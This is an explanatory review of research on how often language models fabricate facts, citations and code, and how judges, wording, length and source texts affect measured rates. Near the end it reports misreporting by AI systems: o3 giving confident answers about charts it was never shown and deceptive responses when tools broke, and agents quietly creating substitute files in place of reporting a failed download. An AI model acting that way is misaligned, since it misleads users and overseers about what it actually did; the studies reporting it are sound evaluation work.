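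Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found that 20% to 28% of the models' claims lacked support under the source-only check. The median was 4% for the much older models in the nine-task comparison. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues used harder documents, including very long texts, video transcripts and European laws in 24 languages. Their checkers may also be too strict, since they rejected about 15% of the claims in human summaries of the laws.

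### Detectors that work better on some tasks

A detector's accuracy can differ between tasks, and that alone can create a gap in measured fabrication rates. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a small classifier on HaluEval, the 2023 collection of planted errors. The classifier correctly judged 97% of answers to questions, 94% of summaries and 83% of dialogue replies.

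Suppose a model's true fabrication rate is 10% in both question answering and dialogue, and the detector is equally likely to misjudge good and bad responses. In question answering, it would flag 97% of the bad responses and 3% of the good ones, for a measured rate of about 12%. In dialogue, it would flag 83% of the bad responses and 17% of the good ones, for a measured rate of about 24%. The detector's errors alone would make fabrication appear nearly twice as common in dialogue.

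These accuracies may reflect HaluEval more than the tasks. Chundru and Biswas removed the source text and ran the classifier again. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors it finds with the share of its flags that are correct, fell from 0.96 to 0.73 for summaries but only from 0.97 to 0.96 for question answering. The researchers suggest that the planted answers contain implausible names or numbers, which the classifier can spot from the question and answer alone. It may also have learned to recognize ChatGPT's style. Either way, it wasn't checking most of those answers against a source, and it may do worse on errors that models make on their own. On biomedical claims from another dataset, it did barely better than chance.

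Dialogue is also harder for larger models, though the evidence is indirect. For *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) inserted one error into each of a set of answers and dialogue summaries. They showed 14 models the original and altered text and asked whether the error was a wrong name, a wrong relationship or an unsupported sentence. GPT-4o did best, with English scores of 88.6% correct for question answering and 80.2% for dialogue summaries. Every model did worse on the summaries in all four languages tested.

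Naming an error's type is a different skill from noticing the error, especially when the original text is available for comparison. GPT-4o also had an advantage, since it had inserted the errors. Still, the consistent gap is a reason to check the judge before accepting high rates from multi-turn conversation benchmarks such as HalluHard.

Vectara's own detector had a balanced accuracy of 56% on the difficult summaries in *FaithBench*, and the best detector reached 58%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on good and bad summaries, so guessing gives 50%. Difficult summaries are a small part of an ordinary dataset, but they matter more when fabrication rates are near 1%, because a few wrong verdicts can change a model's ranking.

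Replacing a judge doesn't always make much difference. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges for AA-Omniscience and two other tests, and updated a fourth test. Most models' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than a point, and the largest change was 2.7 points. The index combines several tests, so scores on AA-Omniscience alone could have changed more, but the general ranking stayed much the same.

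### Could the whole difference be an artifact?

The nine-task comparison measures fabrication in both summaries and biographies as a share of claims, so comparing the two is a good test of whether measurement explains the whole difference. If it did, models would fabricate equally often in every task, but the median model's rate was 4% for summaries and 50.5% for biographies.

For the two true rates to be equal, the judges would have to be very wrong. Start with biographies. The checker may reject some sound claims, for example because Wikipedia leaves them out. But it rejected only 13% of GPT-4's claims in total, so it can't have rejected more than 13% of the sound ones, assuming that it rejects bad claims at least as readily as good ones. If it treats other models' claims the same way, and catches every bad claim, the median model's true rate *r* is at least:

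$$r\geq\frac{0.505-0.13}{1-0.13}\approx 0.43$$

If the judge's 9% error rate on summaries consisted entirely of missed hallucinations, the median hallucination rate would rise from 4% to about 13%. With both corrections as large as possible, 43% of claims in biographies would still lack support, compared with 13% in summaries. These limits are rough because the 9% comes from a small sample and weaker models may include details that Wikipedia is less likely to cover, but faulty judging still can't plausibly explain the whole gap.

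The difficulty of the material is harder to correct for. There is no standard sample of summaries or questions, and the choice of sample can even reverse which task has the higher error rate. Gemini 4 Carbon gives wrong answers to about 5% of very hard questions, while judges rejected at least 20% of the claims that the models tested by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues made in summaries of difficult documents. The models and judges differ, so this doesn't show that summaries are now the riskier task. But because error rates depend on the sample, "models fabricate ten times as often in biographies" can only be true of particular biographies and particular summaries.

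An experiment like the one with Kalai's dissertation, in which one judge checks the same fact in every response, would give better evidence. The researchers would also need to count refusals and omissions the same way for every request, and have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each one. If a difference remained, neither the difficulty of the facts nor the choice of formula could explain it.

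## What happens when the fact stays the same and only the request changes?

In recent experiments, researchers have tried to change only the request a model receives, for example by asking about the same fact in two ways or by adding a demand for citations to a question they have already used. In some of these experiments, the facts being asked about also change, so the results are weaker evidence about wording.

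### One question or five

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tests 16 small open models on the same 3,000 factual questions in two forms. The benchmark, SLAQ, has five questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics, half of them popular and half obscure. In the short form, a model answers each question separately in one sentence. In the long form, it gets all five in a single request. One such request is to discuss the Punic Wars, including when the first one occurred, how long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was and what he crossed Italy with.

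A judge model marks each fact right or wrong in both forms. If $S_k$ is 1 when the short answer to question *k* is right and 0 when it is wrong, and $L_k$ does the same for the long answer, alignment is the share of the *N* facts on which the two marks match:

$$\text{Align}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[S_k=L_k]$$

Two wrong answers count as a match even if they differ, because the researchers wanted to separate facts a model doesn't know from facts it knows but fails to produce. Nearly every model scored between 73% and 78%, so for about a quarter of the facts, the model was right in one form of the request and wrong in the other. A model that got a random 40% of the facts right in each form would score 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%.

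The researchers also calculate a signed score, which gives a fact +1 if both answers are right, −1 if both are wrong and 0 if only one is right. Every model's average was below zero, which the researchers present as their most critical finding. But this average always equals short-form accuracy plus long-form accuracy, minus 1, so a negative score means only that the two accuracies average less than 50%, which is unsurprising for small models and obscure topics.

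All but the two smallest models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately, so they could state some facts when asked directly but not as part of a longer answer. In *HACK* (2025), adding personas or typos to the prompt also caused errors on facts that models knew.

Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several demands at once increasingly strains the model's recall. The later questions may also have been harder, because a language model wrote all five from the Wikipedia article and may have started with the most obvious facts. Short-answer accuracy at each position would show whether they were harder, but the researchers don't report it. The judge also marks a fact wrong if the long answer leaves it out, and the prompt asked for a "clear and concise" answer,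 so some of the decline may come from omissions rather than fabrications.

Right and wrong answers came in streaks. An answer was right 45% of the time if the previous one was right, and 57% of the time after four right answers in a row. It was right 30% of the time if the previous one was wrong, and 24% of the time after three wrong answers in a row. The researchers call this momentum and conclude that errors cascade.

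Differences between topics could produce the same streaks without any momentum. Suppose a model knows 60% of the facts about popular topics and 20% of the facts about obscure ones, and no answer affects the next. If it gets four facts right in a row, the topic is almost certainly a popular one:

$$P(\text{popular}\mid\text{four right})=\frac{0.6^4}{0.6^4+0.2^4}\approx 0.99$$

The model's chance of getting the fifth fact right is then about 60%. The same calculation gives about 33% after a wrong answer, 50% after a right answer and 25% after three wrong answers. All four figures are close to the measured values, so the streaks are weak evidence that one error causes another.

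Finally, the researchers switched off components of four small Qwen models, one at a time, to find the smallest set that accounted for at least 90% of the model's preference for each word of its answer. They then compared the sets for the short and long answers. The overlap, measured as shared components divided by all components in either set, averaged 0.316 for facts the model got right in both answers and 0.272 for facts it got right in only one. A classifier using six such measures predicted whether the two answers would match in 76% of 240 cases, where guessing would give 50%.

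This may not explain why the answers differ. A right answer and a wrong one usually contain different words, and producing different words would probably involve different components anyway.

### Short and long biographies

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested directly whether errors build up. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people, then made the first sentence of each one false and had the model continue. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The false openings lowered the share of supported claims in the first sentences from 97.1% to 83.0%. In the rest of the biographies, the share was 91.2% after a false opening and 90.8% after the original one, so the planted errors didn't spread.

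A birth date is a mild test case, because little else in a biography depends on it. A false statement about someone's profession might do more damage. Errors can also persist between turns of a conversation. In *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, models repeated between 4% and 20% of the wrong references from their first reply.

Asking for longer texts did lower the share of supported claims. When the requested length rose from about 100 words to about 500, the share fell from 94.5% to 90.5% for biographies and from 98.1% to 96.9% for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. These drops are small, but a longer text also has more claims. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has five times as many claims as a 100-word one, and 9.5% of them are unsupported instead of 5.5%. It therefore contains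 nearly nine times as many unsupported claims.

To find the cause, the researchers first had the model write a section on a person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on the person's career. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words lowered the accuracy of the second by only 0.2 points, so the amount of preceding text wasn't the cause. They then compared 400 words on one part of a life with 200 words on each of two parts, and accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher with two parts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues conclude that the model gives its most reliable facts first and less certain ones when it has to keep going, which they call "facts exhaustion".

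One of their own examples doesn't quite fit. In a 200-word biography of Nisar Ahmad Kakru, an Indian judge, GPT-4o wrongly said that he became chief justice of a high court in 2009. The 100-word version had dated the start of the appointment to February 2010, so the model hadn't run out of facts about it. It answered the same question differently in a longer text, much as the small models did with their five-part requests.

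The two-topic experiment is still good evidence for exhaustion, though only in GPT-4o, which is now an old model. It also means that asking for more words changes more than the wording of the request, because a longer biography contains additional facts, and those facts tend to be harder.

### Asking for references

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, kept the questions and models the same and varied the instructions, including whether they asked for citations. The 900 questions concern US court cases, scientific papers and medicine. A third have well-known sources, a third obscure ones and a third no correct source. Naboulsi published the hypotheses and planned analysis before running any model.

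Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but reduced it in the three original base models, which had only been pretrained. The effect of asking was 47.8 percentage points higher in the post-trained models. When three more models were added to the sample, the difference was 41.5 points. Unlike the original three, the added base model fabricated more when asked for citations.

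Asking for citations usually makes an answer longer too, so Naboulsi compared it with asking for a longer answer without citations. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 28.4 points more. The difference was only 12.6 points in the analysis planned in advance, before Naboulsi corrected problems with the automated checks. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but length alone doesn't explain it.

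Some increase is inevitable, because an answer without citations can't contain a fake one. Naboulsi also points out that post-trained models may just be better at following prompts. The experiment does show that someone who asks one of these models for sources is likely to get invented ones, even if the model would have answered the question without inventing any.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked for references every time, which avoided the problem of answers without citations. They gave four models without search access 144 academic questions and checked the references against two databases. The table shows the share of references they could match to a real publication.

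| Model | Plain request | Don't claim access to training documents | Survey of the literature | Limited range of recent years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 34.9% | 47.5% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 17.5% | 20.3% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 7.8% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 4.5% | 3.8% | 1.1% |

The check labelled many of the remaining references "unresolved" rather than fabricated. When the researchers examined 35 of these by hand, they found 16 fabrications, 4 real papers and 15 that they couldn't settle. But the share labelled as fabricated followed the same pattern, rising with the date limit from 16% to 35% for Claude Sonnet and from 28% to 45% for GPT-4o.

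The date limit worsened the two larger models' results by far the most, and it is the only one of these instructions that changes which papers count as correct. All the date ranges ended in 2025, and half covered five years or less, which ruled out older and better-known work. The models kept to the dates in at least 97% of their references but cited papers that the researchers couldn't find. The other instructions left the same papers eligible and had much less effect, and Claude Sonnet did better on the survey than on the plain request.

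The same problem affects a larger audit. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models in four fields for the most important and influential papers on a topic ("seminal") and for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025 ("recent"). The fabrication rate was 55.0% for seminal references and 74.1% for recent ones. Every model did worse on the recent ones, by 12 to 24 points.

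A 1995 paper that thousands of others cite could be a good answer to a prompt for influential papers but not to a prompt for recent ones. Recent papers appear less often in training data, and some were published after a model's training ended. Naser gives the same explanation for the gap, so the result is about how well the training data covers different papers rather than about the word "recent". To isolate the effect of the wording, a researcher would have to ask for the same 2021 paper twice, describing it once as recent and once as influential.

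Both rates are also probably too high. Naser counted a reference as hallucinated unless it closely matched a database record, and 58% of those counted as hallucinated were near matches. In a sample of 75 near matches, 71 were real papers. Counting all the near matches as real would lower the overall fabrication rate from 42% to 17%. Even 42% is lower than both 74.1% and 55.0%, so those two rates can't cover the whole audit. Naser also gave the models lists of real papers to choose from in some prompts, which probably explains the difference.

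In the audit condition that Naser calls "unprompted", the models produced no citations in 3,030 responses. Naser concludes that citation fabrication comes from the prompt rather than the model. However, the prompts in this condition included an instruction not to cite anything, so the result shows only that the models followed it.

### Impossible code in ten styles

For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan wrote 270 programming requests that no code can satisfy. Some involve a software package that doesn't exist. Others require something mathematically impossible, such as counting exactly how many different items appear in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. The right response is usually to say that the request can't be met. Across 17 open models, 54% of responses contained code with no basis in real software or theory, 31% were refusals, and 15% were other sound answers,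 such as using the real package when the request had misspelled its name.

The researchers presented each request in one of ten styles.

| How the request is presented | Number of requests | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| An example for internal documentation | 23 | 64% |
| Part of modernizing a service | 26 | 63% |
| "Here's a task" | 31 | 61% |
| A bare instruction | 30 | 58% |
| Something a tech lead asked for | 29 | 56% |
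| Work on a deadline | 24 | 52% |
| An invitation to program together | 24 | 50% |
| A "how can I" question asking for a minimal example | 21 | 49% |
| A quick, casual question | 30 | 44% |
| A question from someone learning the language | 32 | 43% |

Fabrication was most common when the request sounded like routine work that someone had already approved, and least common when it sounded like an open question. The documentation style was about 21 points above the two styles with the least fabrication (95% confidence interval 8 to 34). Social pressure doesn't seem to explain this order, because requests that mentioned a deadline or a boss fell in the middle.

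That interval is wide because no request appears in more than one style. The researchers assigned the styles more or less at random, so the documentation style could have ended up with harder requests by chance. An imbalance like that is less likely because the order of the styles stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for the average rate in each of 24 request categories. Presenting all 270 requests in all ten styles would have removed the problem.

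The researchers also report that which prompt was used explains 34% of the variation in outcomes, while which model was used explains 15%. The 34% includes everything about a prompt, and style seems to be a small part of it, since the rates in the table imply that style explains only about 2% of the variation. With so few requests per style, random differences in difficulty would produce about 1% even if style had no effect.

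The content of the request matters far more. When a request named a nonexistent package from npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, models went along with it 94% of the time. When a request misspelled the name of a real package, they went along with it 14% of the time. Both kinds of request contain a false name, but the fictional names, such as *dotenv-vault-lite*, look ordinary.

As a control, the researchers slightly edited 91 of the requests so that real code could satisfy them, for example by replacing a fictional package with a real one. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 such requests. The lower fabrication rate for learners' questions therefore doesn't come from a general reluctance to answer them. The models also fabricated in 5% of their responses to solvable requests. MiniMax-M3, for example, used methods that don't exist in Java's standard library.

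In 19% of the fabrications, the model warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. Without these hedged answers, the overall fabrication rate would be about 44% instead of 54%. Hedged answers accounted for 29% of the fabrications by the three most reliable models. Dasu, Kundu and Tan suggest that models learn to notice a problem before they learn to act on it. This is plausible, but the percentages are rough, because the judge model's label for the type of fabrication matched the human annotator's in only 67% of the cases compared.

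The hedged answers show that a model can detect a problem and still produce what the user asked for. A test that checks only for expressions of doubt would count these answers as successes, even though the user would get code that depends on something fictional.

### False assumptions

Davide and Collovà tested Minerva-7B, an Italian model, on 25 facts, with five ways of introducing a falsehood about each. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model made one to four errors out of 25, depending on the wording. When the prompt presupposed the falsehood, the model made 18.

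The five versions do not always ask the same question, although the paper says they do. For example, the open versions ask for the name of the French capital, but one presupposing prompt asks how many people live in "London, capital of France". Of the 25 presupposing prompts in the paper's appendix, 19 ask about something other than the fact under test.

An answer passes only if it states the correct fact, so a model that gives London's real population but doesn't correct the mistake about France fails without having invented anything. A fabrication is more likely when the question has no true answer, as when a model is asked what year Einstein published the theory of evolution. Minerva made no errors about that fact in any of the five versions. The experiment therefore shows that the model often leaves a false assumption uncorrected when the question is about something else, but not that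 presupposition makes it fabricate more.

A larger test supports the idea that assumptions in a request matter. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reports accuracy on false claims at five levels, from 0 to 4, with requests at higher levels presupposing the claim more strongly. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 72.7% at level 0 to 15.5% at level 4. With medium reasoning, it fell from 78.8% to 29.6%. Qwen 3 8B's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 36.5% without reasoning and from 80.0% to 55.2% with it.

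These drops are far larger than the differences between styles of code request. As in the Minerva experiment, though, an inaccurate answer may repeat the user's error rather than add a new one. Models often do both, because an article that supports a false claim needs evidence, and there is no real evidence to give.

*FramingQA* (2026) keeps the facts fixed and separately tests two ways of suggesting an answer, which are wording the question in a biased way and putting a biased premise before a neutral question. It tests nine open models on law, medicine, finance and simulated robots. Models with high accuracy on each version didn't always answer consistently across versions. Average accuracy can hide this, because a model can score the same on two wordings while getting different questions right in each.

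### Which parts of a request matter?

Wording still affects how often models fabricate when the facts stay the same, but tone seems to be a small part of it. The strongest effects come from what the request requires the answer to contain. If a user asks the same question but demands citations, the model has to supply them and can invent them. If the request contains a false assumption, the model builds on it unless it corrects the user. The evidence that a fact's position in an answer matters is weaker, because nobody has checked whether the later facts were harder to begin with.

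Asking for recent papers or a longer biography raises fabrication mainly because it calls for facts that the model has learned less well. This still matters to users, who don't choose their requests at random. But a biography can therefore have a higher fabrication rate than a quick question even if the model handles each fact the same way in both.

Length alone probably can't explain the gap between biographies and summaries. Going from 100 to 500 words raised GPT-4o's rate of unsupported claims by 4 points, while the nine-task comparison found a 10-point gap between the two tasks for the older GPT-4. The models and fact-checking methods differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

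## Does a source text in the prompt explain the difference?

Summaries and biographies also differ in where the facts come from, because a request for a summary includes them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a mechanism called attention determines how strongly each part of the text so far, including the prompt, affects the next token. If an article in the prompt gives 1987 as the year a company opened, the model can draw mostly on "1987" and copy it. Without the article, the year has to come from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A fact that appeared only once or twice in the training text may have had little effect on those numbers, so the model gives several years similar probabilities and may write one of them anyway.

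A model can still make mistakes when copying from a source text. If a contract gives customers 45 days to pay, the model may write "30 days", the usual term, because its memory overrides the text. It may infer too much, for example that a director who resigned two days after an audit resigned because of it. It may merge details and give one executive's job title to another. It may also describe a document it never received, perhaps because an upload failed.

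In ordinary summaries, memory seems to cause a minority of the errors. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, sorted the 750 summaries in *FaithBench* by the worst error that most annotators agreed on. In 84 of the 547 summaries with an error (15%), the worst error was a true addition from outside the article. Ravichander and colleagues found 17 outside additions among 100 unsupported statements. The 15% leaves out false additions from memory, so memory's full share is probably higher. It could be higher still for documents that, unlike most news articles, contradict what the model learned in training.

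### Three tasks with a source

If only grounding mattered, a model would fabricate equally often in every task that supplies a source. Tamber and colleagues tested this with material from RAGTruth, a 2024 collection in which people marked the hallucinations in responses from six older models. It has three tasks: answering a question from supplied passages, summarizing an article, and turning Yelp's structured data about a business into an overview, which is called "data-to-text" writing.

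Their judge, FaithJudge, uses OpenAI's o3-mini. Before it grades a response, it receives other models' responses to the same source, marked by human annotators, as examples of the errors that source tends to provoke. On RAGTruth, its balanced accuracy was about 85% for each of the three tasks, so uneven judging probably doesn't explain the differences between the tasks.

The table shows the share of responses that contained a hallucination or failed to do the task. The last column covers 72 of the deliberately difficult articles in *FaithBench*.

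| Model | Answering questions | Summarizing | Data-to-text | Summarizing difficult articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | 9% | 4% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1% | 7% | 13% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9% | 15% | 13% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4% | 9% | 22% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 13% | 51% | 44% |
| All 12 models | 6% | 10% | 19% | 40% |

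The average error rate varied by a factor of three across the three RAGTruth tasks, even though every prompt contained a source. Length may explain some of this, because a single unsupported claim counts against the whole response. If each claim had a 1.5% chance of being unsupported, about 6% of four-claim answers and 19% of fourteen-claim overviews would contain an error. Tamber and colleagues don't report how many claims the responses contained. Length can't be the only factor, though, because the tasks don't rank in the same order for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro made fewer errors in data-to-text writing than in summaries, while Llama 3.1 8B made four times as many in data-to-text writing as in summaries.

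The choice of articles mattered more than the choice of task. In one set of articles, 10% of summaries had errors, compared with 40% in the other. On a later copy of the ranking, hosted by Ecosyste.ms, Gemini 2.5 Flash led with an overall error rate of 6%, but it made errors in 19% of the difficult summaries.

These rates don't describe everyday use, because Tamber and colleagues kept only the RAGTruth sources that had led at least one of the six older models to hallucinate. This selection raises all the rates. It probably also makes the tasks look more alike than they are, because it removes the most material from the tasks in which errors are rare.

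### The end of a long summary

The source is in the prompt from the first sentence of a summary to the last, so a model that simply copied from it should be as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found that three of four small models were not. They split each summary into sentences and each sentence $s_i$ into atomic claims $a_{i1}, \dots, a_{iN_i}$. A separate model then estimated how strongly each part $d_m$ of the source supports each claim, and the sentence's score is the average of the best matches:

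$$\text{Faithfulness}(s_i)=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\max_{m}\,\text{Entail}(a_{ij},d_m)$$

The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to summarize Wikipedia text, with summaries ranging from about 200 words for the shortest documents to 2,000 for the longest. Its scores for successive fifths of the summary, averaged over the eight document lengths, were 0.75, 0.71, 0.69, 0.67 and 0.62. Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also got worse towards the end, but Mistral 7B scored 0.80 in the first fifth and 0.82 in the last.

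GPT-4o's long biographies became less accurate because the model ran out of facts it could reproduce reliably. That can't be the reason here, since a summary at most 30% as long as its source leaves plenty of material unused. Yang and colleagues point to attention instead. When Llama wrote its last sentence, it put nearly four times as much attention weight on the summary so far as it had when writing earlier sentences. Mistral's attention stayed about the same throughout. This fits the idea that a model comes to rely less on the source and more on its own text, but the comparison covers only two models, and a model always has more earlier summary to attend to when it writes the last sentence.

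The scoring may also exaggerate the decline. Final sentences often draw a general conclusion from the whole document, which no single part of the source fully supports. Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries as a control, and the scores dipped in the middle, then recovered at the end. But those summaries were CNN and Daily Mail article highlights, which rarely end with a general conclusion.

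The remedies they tried provide better evidence. When Llama summarized a document in separate chunks and then merged the results, the score for the last fifth rose from 0.64 to 0.75. Another method, AdaCAD, adjusts the choice of each token to favour the supplied text over memory. It raised the scores for the first four fifths but left the last at 0.64. Favouring the source more strongly was therefore not enough to fix the ending, but splitting the work into shorter pieces mostly fixed it.

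### Questions about facts that are not in the text

Newer models can use a source very reliably when the task is simple. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on a fictional reference work called the Book of Veyra. A program generated the book's 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures from random tables, so no model could have learned about them in training. The models received between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of the book, in four formats.

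Some questions asked for a detail that the text never gave, and in 5,760 responses no model invented one. These responses came from far fewer distinct questions, probably 120, because Eliav asked several models each question three times in every format. Other questions included a false figure, such as a star's width of 500,000 kilometres when the text gave 412,000. The models agreed with the false figure in only 19 responses in the whole experiment.

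A model that refused every question would also score zero for fabrication, and refusals became common in long texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the false-figure questions at 2,000 tokens but 90% of them at 128,000, the longest text it received. Sonnet 5 refused 79% at 512,000. But refusals can't explain the result for short texts, where Haiku also found nearly all the details that were present.

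The zero is compatible with high error rates in summaries because a model can fail at the two tasks in different ways. A question about a missing detail calls for one value, and a model that can't find it can decline to answer. A summary needs several sentences, and the model has to select, shorten and combine material to write them. Most errors in summaries distort something the document does contain, and a question about an absent fact can't reveal that kind of error.

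Some answers to Eliav's questions about details that were present in the text were wrong. Given 512,000 tokens of markdown (text formatted with headings and bullet points), Sonnet 5 failed on 20 of 60 questions. It said that it had insufficient information in about 15 of those and gave a wrong value in about five. The invented names also made the test easier in one respect, because the models had no prior knowledge of Veyra that could conflict with the text. The most similar task in the FaithJudge comparison is question answering, where two Gemini models already had only one bad response each in 139.

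### Memory, search and documents

Comparing the same models with and without a source shows more directly what a source contributes. In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models for the FACTS leaderboard. The models had to answer 2,104 questions from memory, answer 1,884 questions with a search engine, and write long responses about a set of long documents. Below, the share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of correct answers and abstentions.

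| Model | Memory: correct | Memory: wrong | Search: correct | Search: wrong | Document score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 22% | 84% | 12% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 35% | 64% | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 31% | 78% | 13% | 70% |
| o3 | 57% | 41% | 75% | 18% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% | 55% | 73% | 10% | 62% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 16% | 68% | 10% | 58% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 16% | 70% | 67% | 12% | 43% |
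| All 15 models | 16–76% | 16–70% | 60–84% | 8–32% | 29–74% |

Every model gave fewer wrong answers with search, and the median share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 13%. However, the memory and search sets contain different questions. For the memory set, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open models had all failed. For the search set, they dropped questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and many of the remaining questions take several steps to answer. One asks for the month in 2017 when the European Medicines Agency granted a particular status to a drug identified only by a database number.

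A model with a search engine may still miss the right page or use it badly. On one group of two-step questions, early Gemini models answered 30% correctly without search and only 38% with it. Models with web search also fabricated often in *HalluHard*'s conversations.

A test that supplies sources may fail to detect a model's tendency to guess, because guessing does less harm when the model can usually find the answer. From memory, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each answered 16% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5 mini declined 68%, while Grok 4 Fast declined 14% and got 70% wrong. With search, GPT-5 mini got 10% wrong and Grok 4 Fast got 12% wrong.

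The document score is much stricter. A response passes only if it addresses the request and a judge finds every claim in it grounded in the prompt, so a score of 74% doesn't mean that 26% of the claims were fabricated. The judges also reject more responses than people do. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses, and the accuracy figures they report imply that people rejected 68, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 75 and GPT-5 rejected 115. People accepted 69 of the 115 that GPT-5 rejected.

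Skill with documents seems largely separate from knowledge. Document scores have a rank correlation of about 0.28 with memory scores and about 0.04 with search scores. Of 15 models, o3 ranked fourth both from memory and with search, but fourteenth with documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked second with documents and last with search. If a source simply replaced recall with copying, models would differ much less when given one.

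### When the source is missing

Deleting the source from a prompt leaves the model and the questions unchanged. OpenAI did this with CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, by removing all the images. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports a test with broken browsing tools, in which o3 gave deceptive responses 61% of the time and GPT-5 did so 11% of the time.

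A model may be able to answer an ordinary question from memory, but it can't read a value off a chart it hasn't been given. Overconfidence in recalled facts therefore can't explain o3's high rate. The question's wording implies that there is a chart, and o3 usually answered as if there were.

GPT-5 did better after training on cases very similar to those in the test. OpenAI removed important content from some requests, disabled tools or made them return errors in others, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The test shows that such training works on the kind of problem it targets, but it is weaker evidence that the training works on problems that look different.

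The same document has results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered without web access. o3 got 54% right and 46% wrong, so it declined almost none. GPT-5 got 55% right and 40% wrong, so it declined about 5%. Neither test supplies a source, so the presence or absence of one can't explain why GPT-5 answered 9% of the questions about missing charts but about 95% of the questions from memory. It also can't explain why o3 and GPT-5 behaved so differently on the same prompts with missing images. GPT-5's results may differ between the tests partly because a missing image is easier to notice than a gap in one's knowledge.

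Missing files cause similar problems for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents had to work with a file that they couldn't download. They often created a substitute on the user's computer instead of reporting the failure. GPT-5 scored well on the study's measure of this deception but still frequently wrote its own source file. A missing source can thus lead a model to fabricate both an answer and the document that is supposed to support it.

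### How much of the gap is grounding?

The nine-task comparison by Ravichander and colleagues allows a rough estimate, because two of its tasks, summarizing and simplifying, supply a source text. For the median model, the gap in fabrication rates between summaries and biographies is 46.5 percentage points. Simplifying is 5.5 points worse than summarizing even though both tasks supply a source, so the lack of a source could explain the other 41 points. For GPT-4, the gap is 10 points and simplifying is 2 points worse than summarizing, which leaves 8. Length may account for some of those 8, since GPT-4o's rate rose by 4 points when its biographies grew from 100 to 500 words. Whether the prompt supplies a source could therefore explain most of the gap for the weaker models and between 4 and 8 of the 10 points for GPT-4.

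These estimates are generous, because the biographies also covered different and possibly more obscure facts. The drop from 40% to 13% on the FACTS leaderboard also suggests a large effect, but has the same weakness. A cleaner test would ask for the same biographies twice, once with a full set of documents and once without.

A source text in the prompt explains much less about why fabrication rates differ among tasks that all have one, or among tasks that all lack one, such as writing code and writing biographies.

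## Does conversation make models fabricate more?

A chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies and the user's claims. If its first reply cites an invented court case, that case becomes part of the prompt for the second, and so does any mistake the user makes. Conversation could therefore make fabrication more common by giving the model a bad source, just as a good document can make it less common.

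The problem is older than today's chatbots. In 2022 Dziri and colleagues found that standard datasets for training dialogue systems were full of unsupported statements, so a system trained to imitate those replies would have learned to make such statements too. This explains less about current assistants, which learn from much more varied text and then go through post-training.

### How HalluHard works

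*HalluHard*, released in February 2026, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on coding. The legal questions include bar exam problems, such as whether a witness may repeat what a defendant said the night before an alleged assault. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of those papers have 5 to 30 citations, and half have more than 1,000. The medical questions come from published guidelines. One coding question is a request for five libraries in the programming language Scala that keep a cluster of computers in sync by a particular method.

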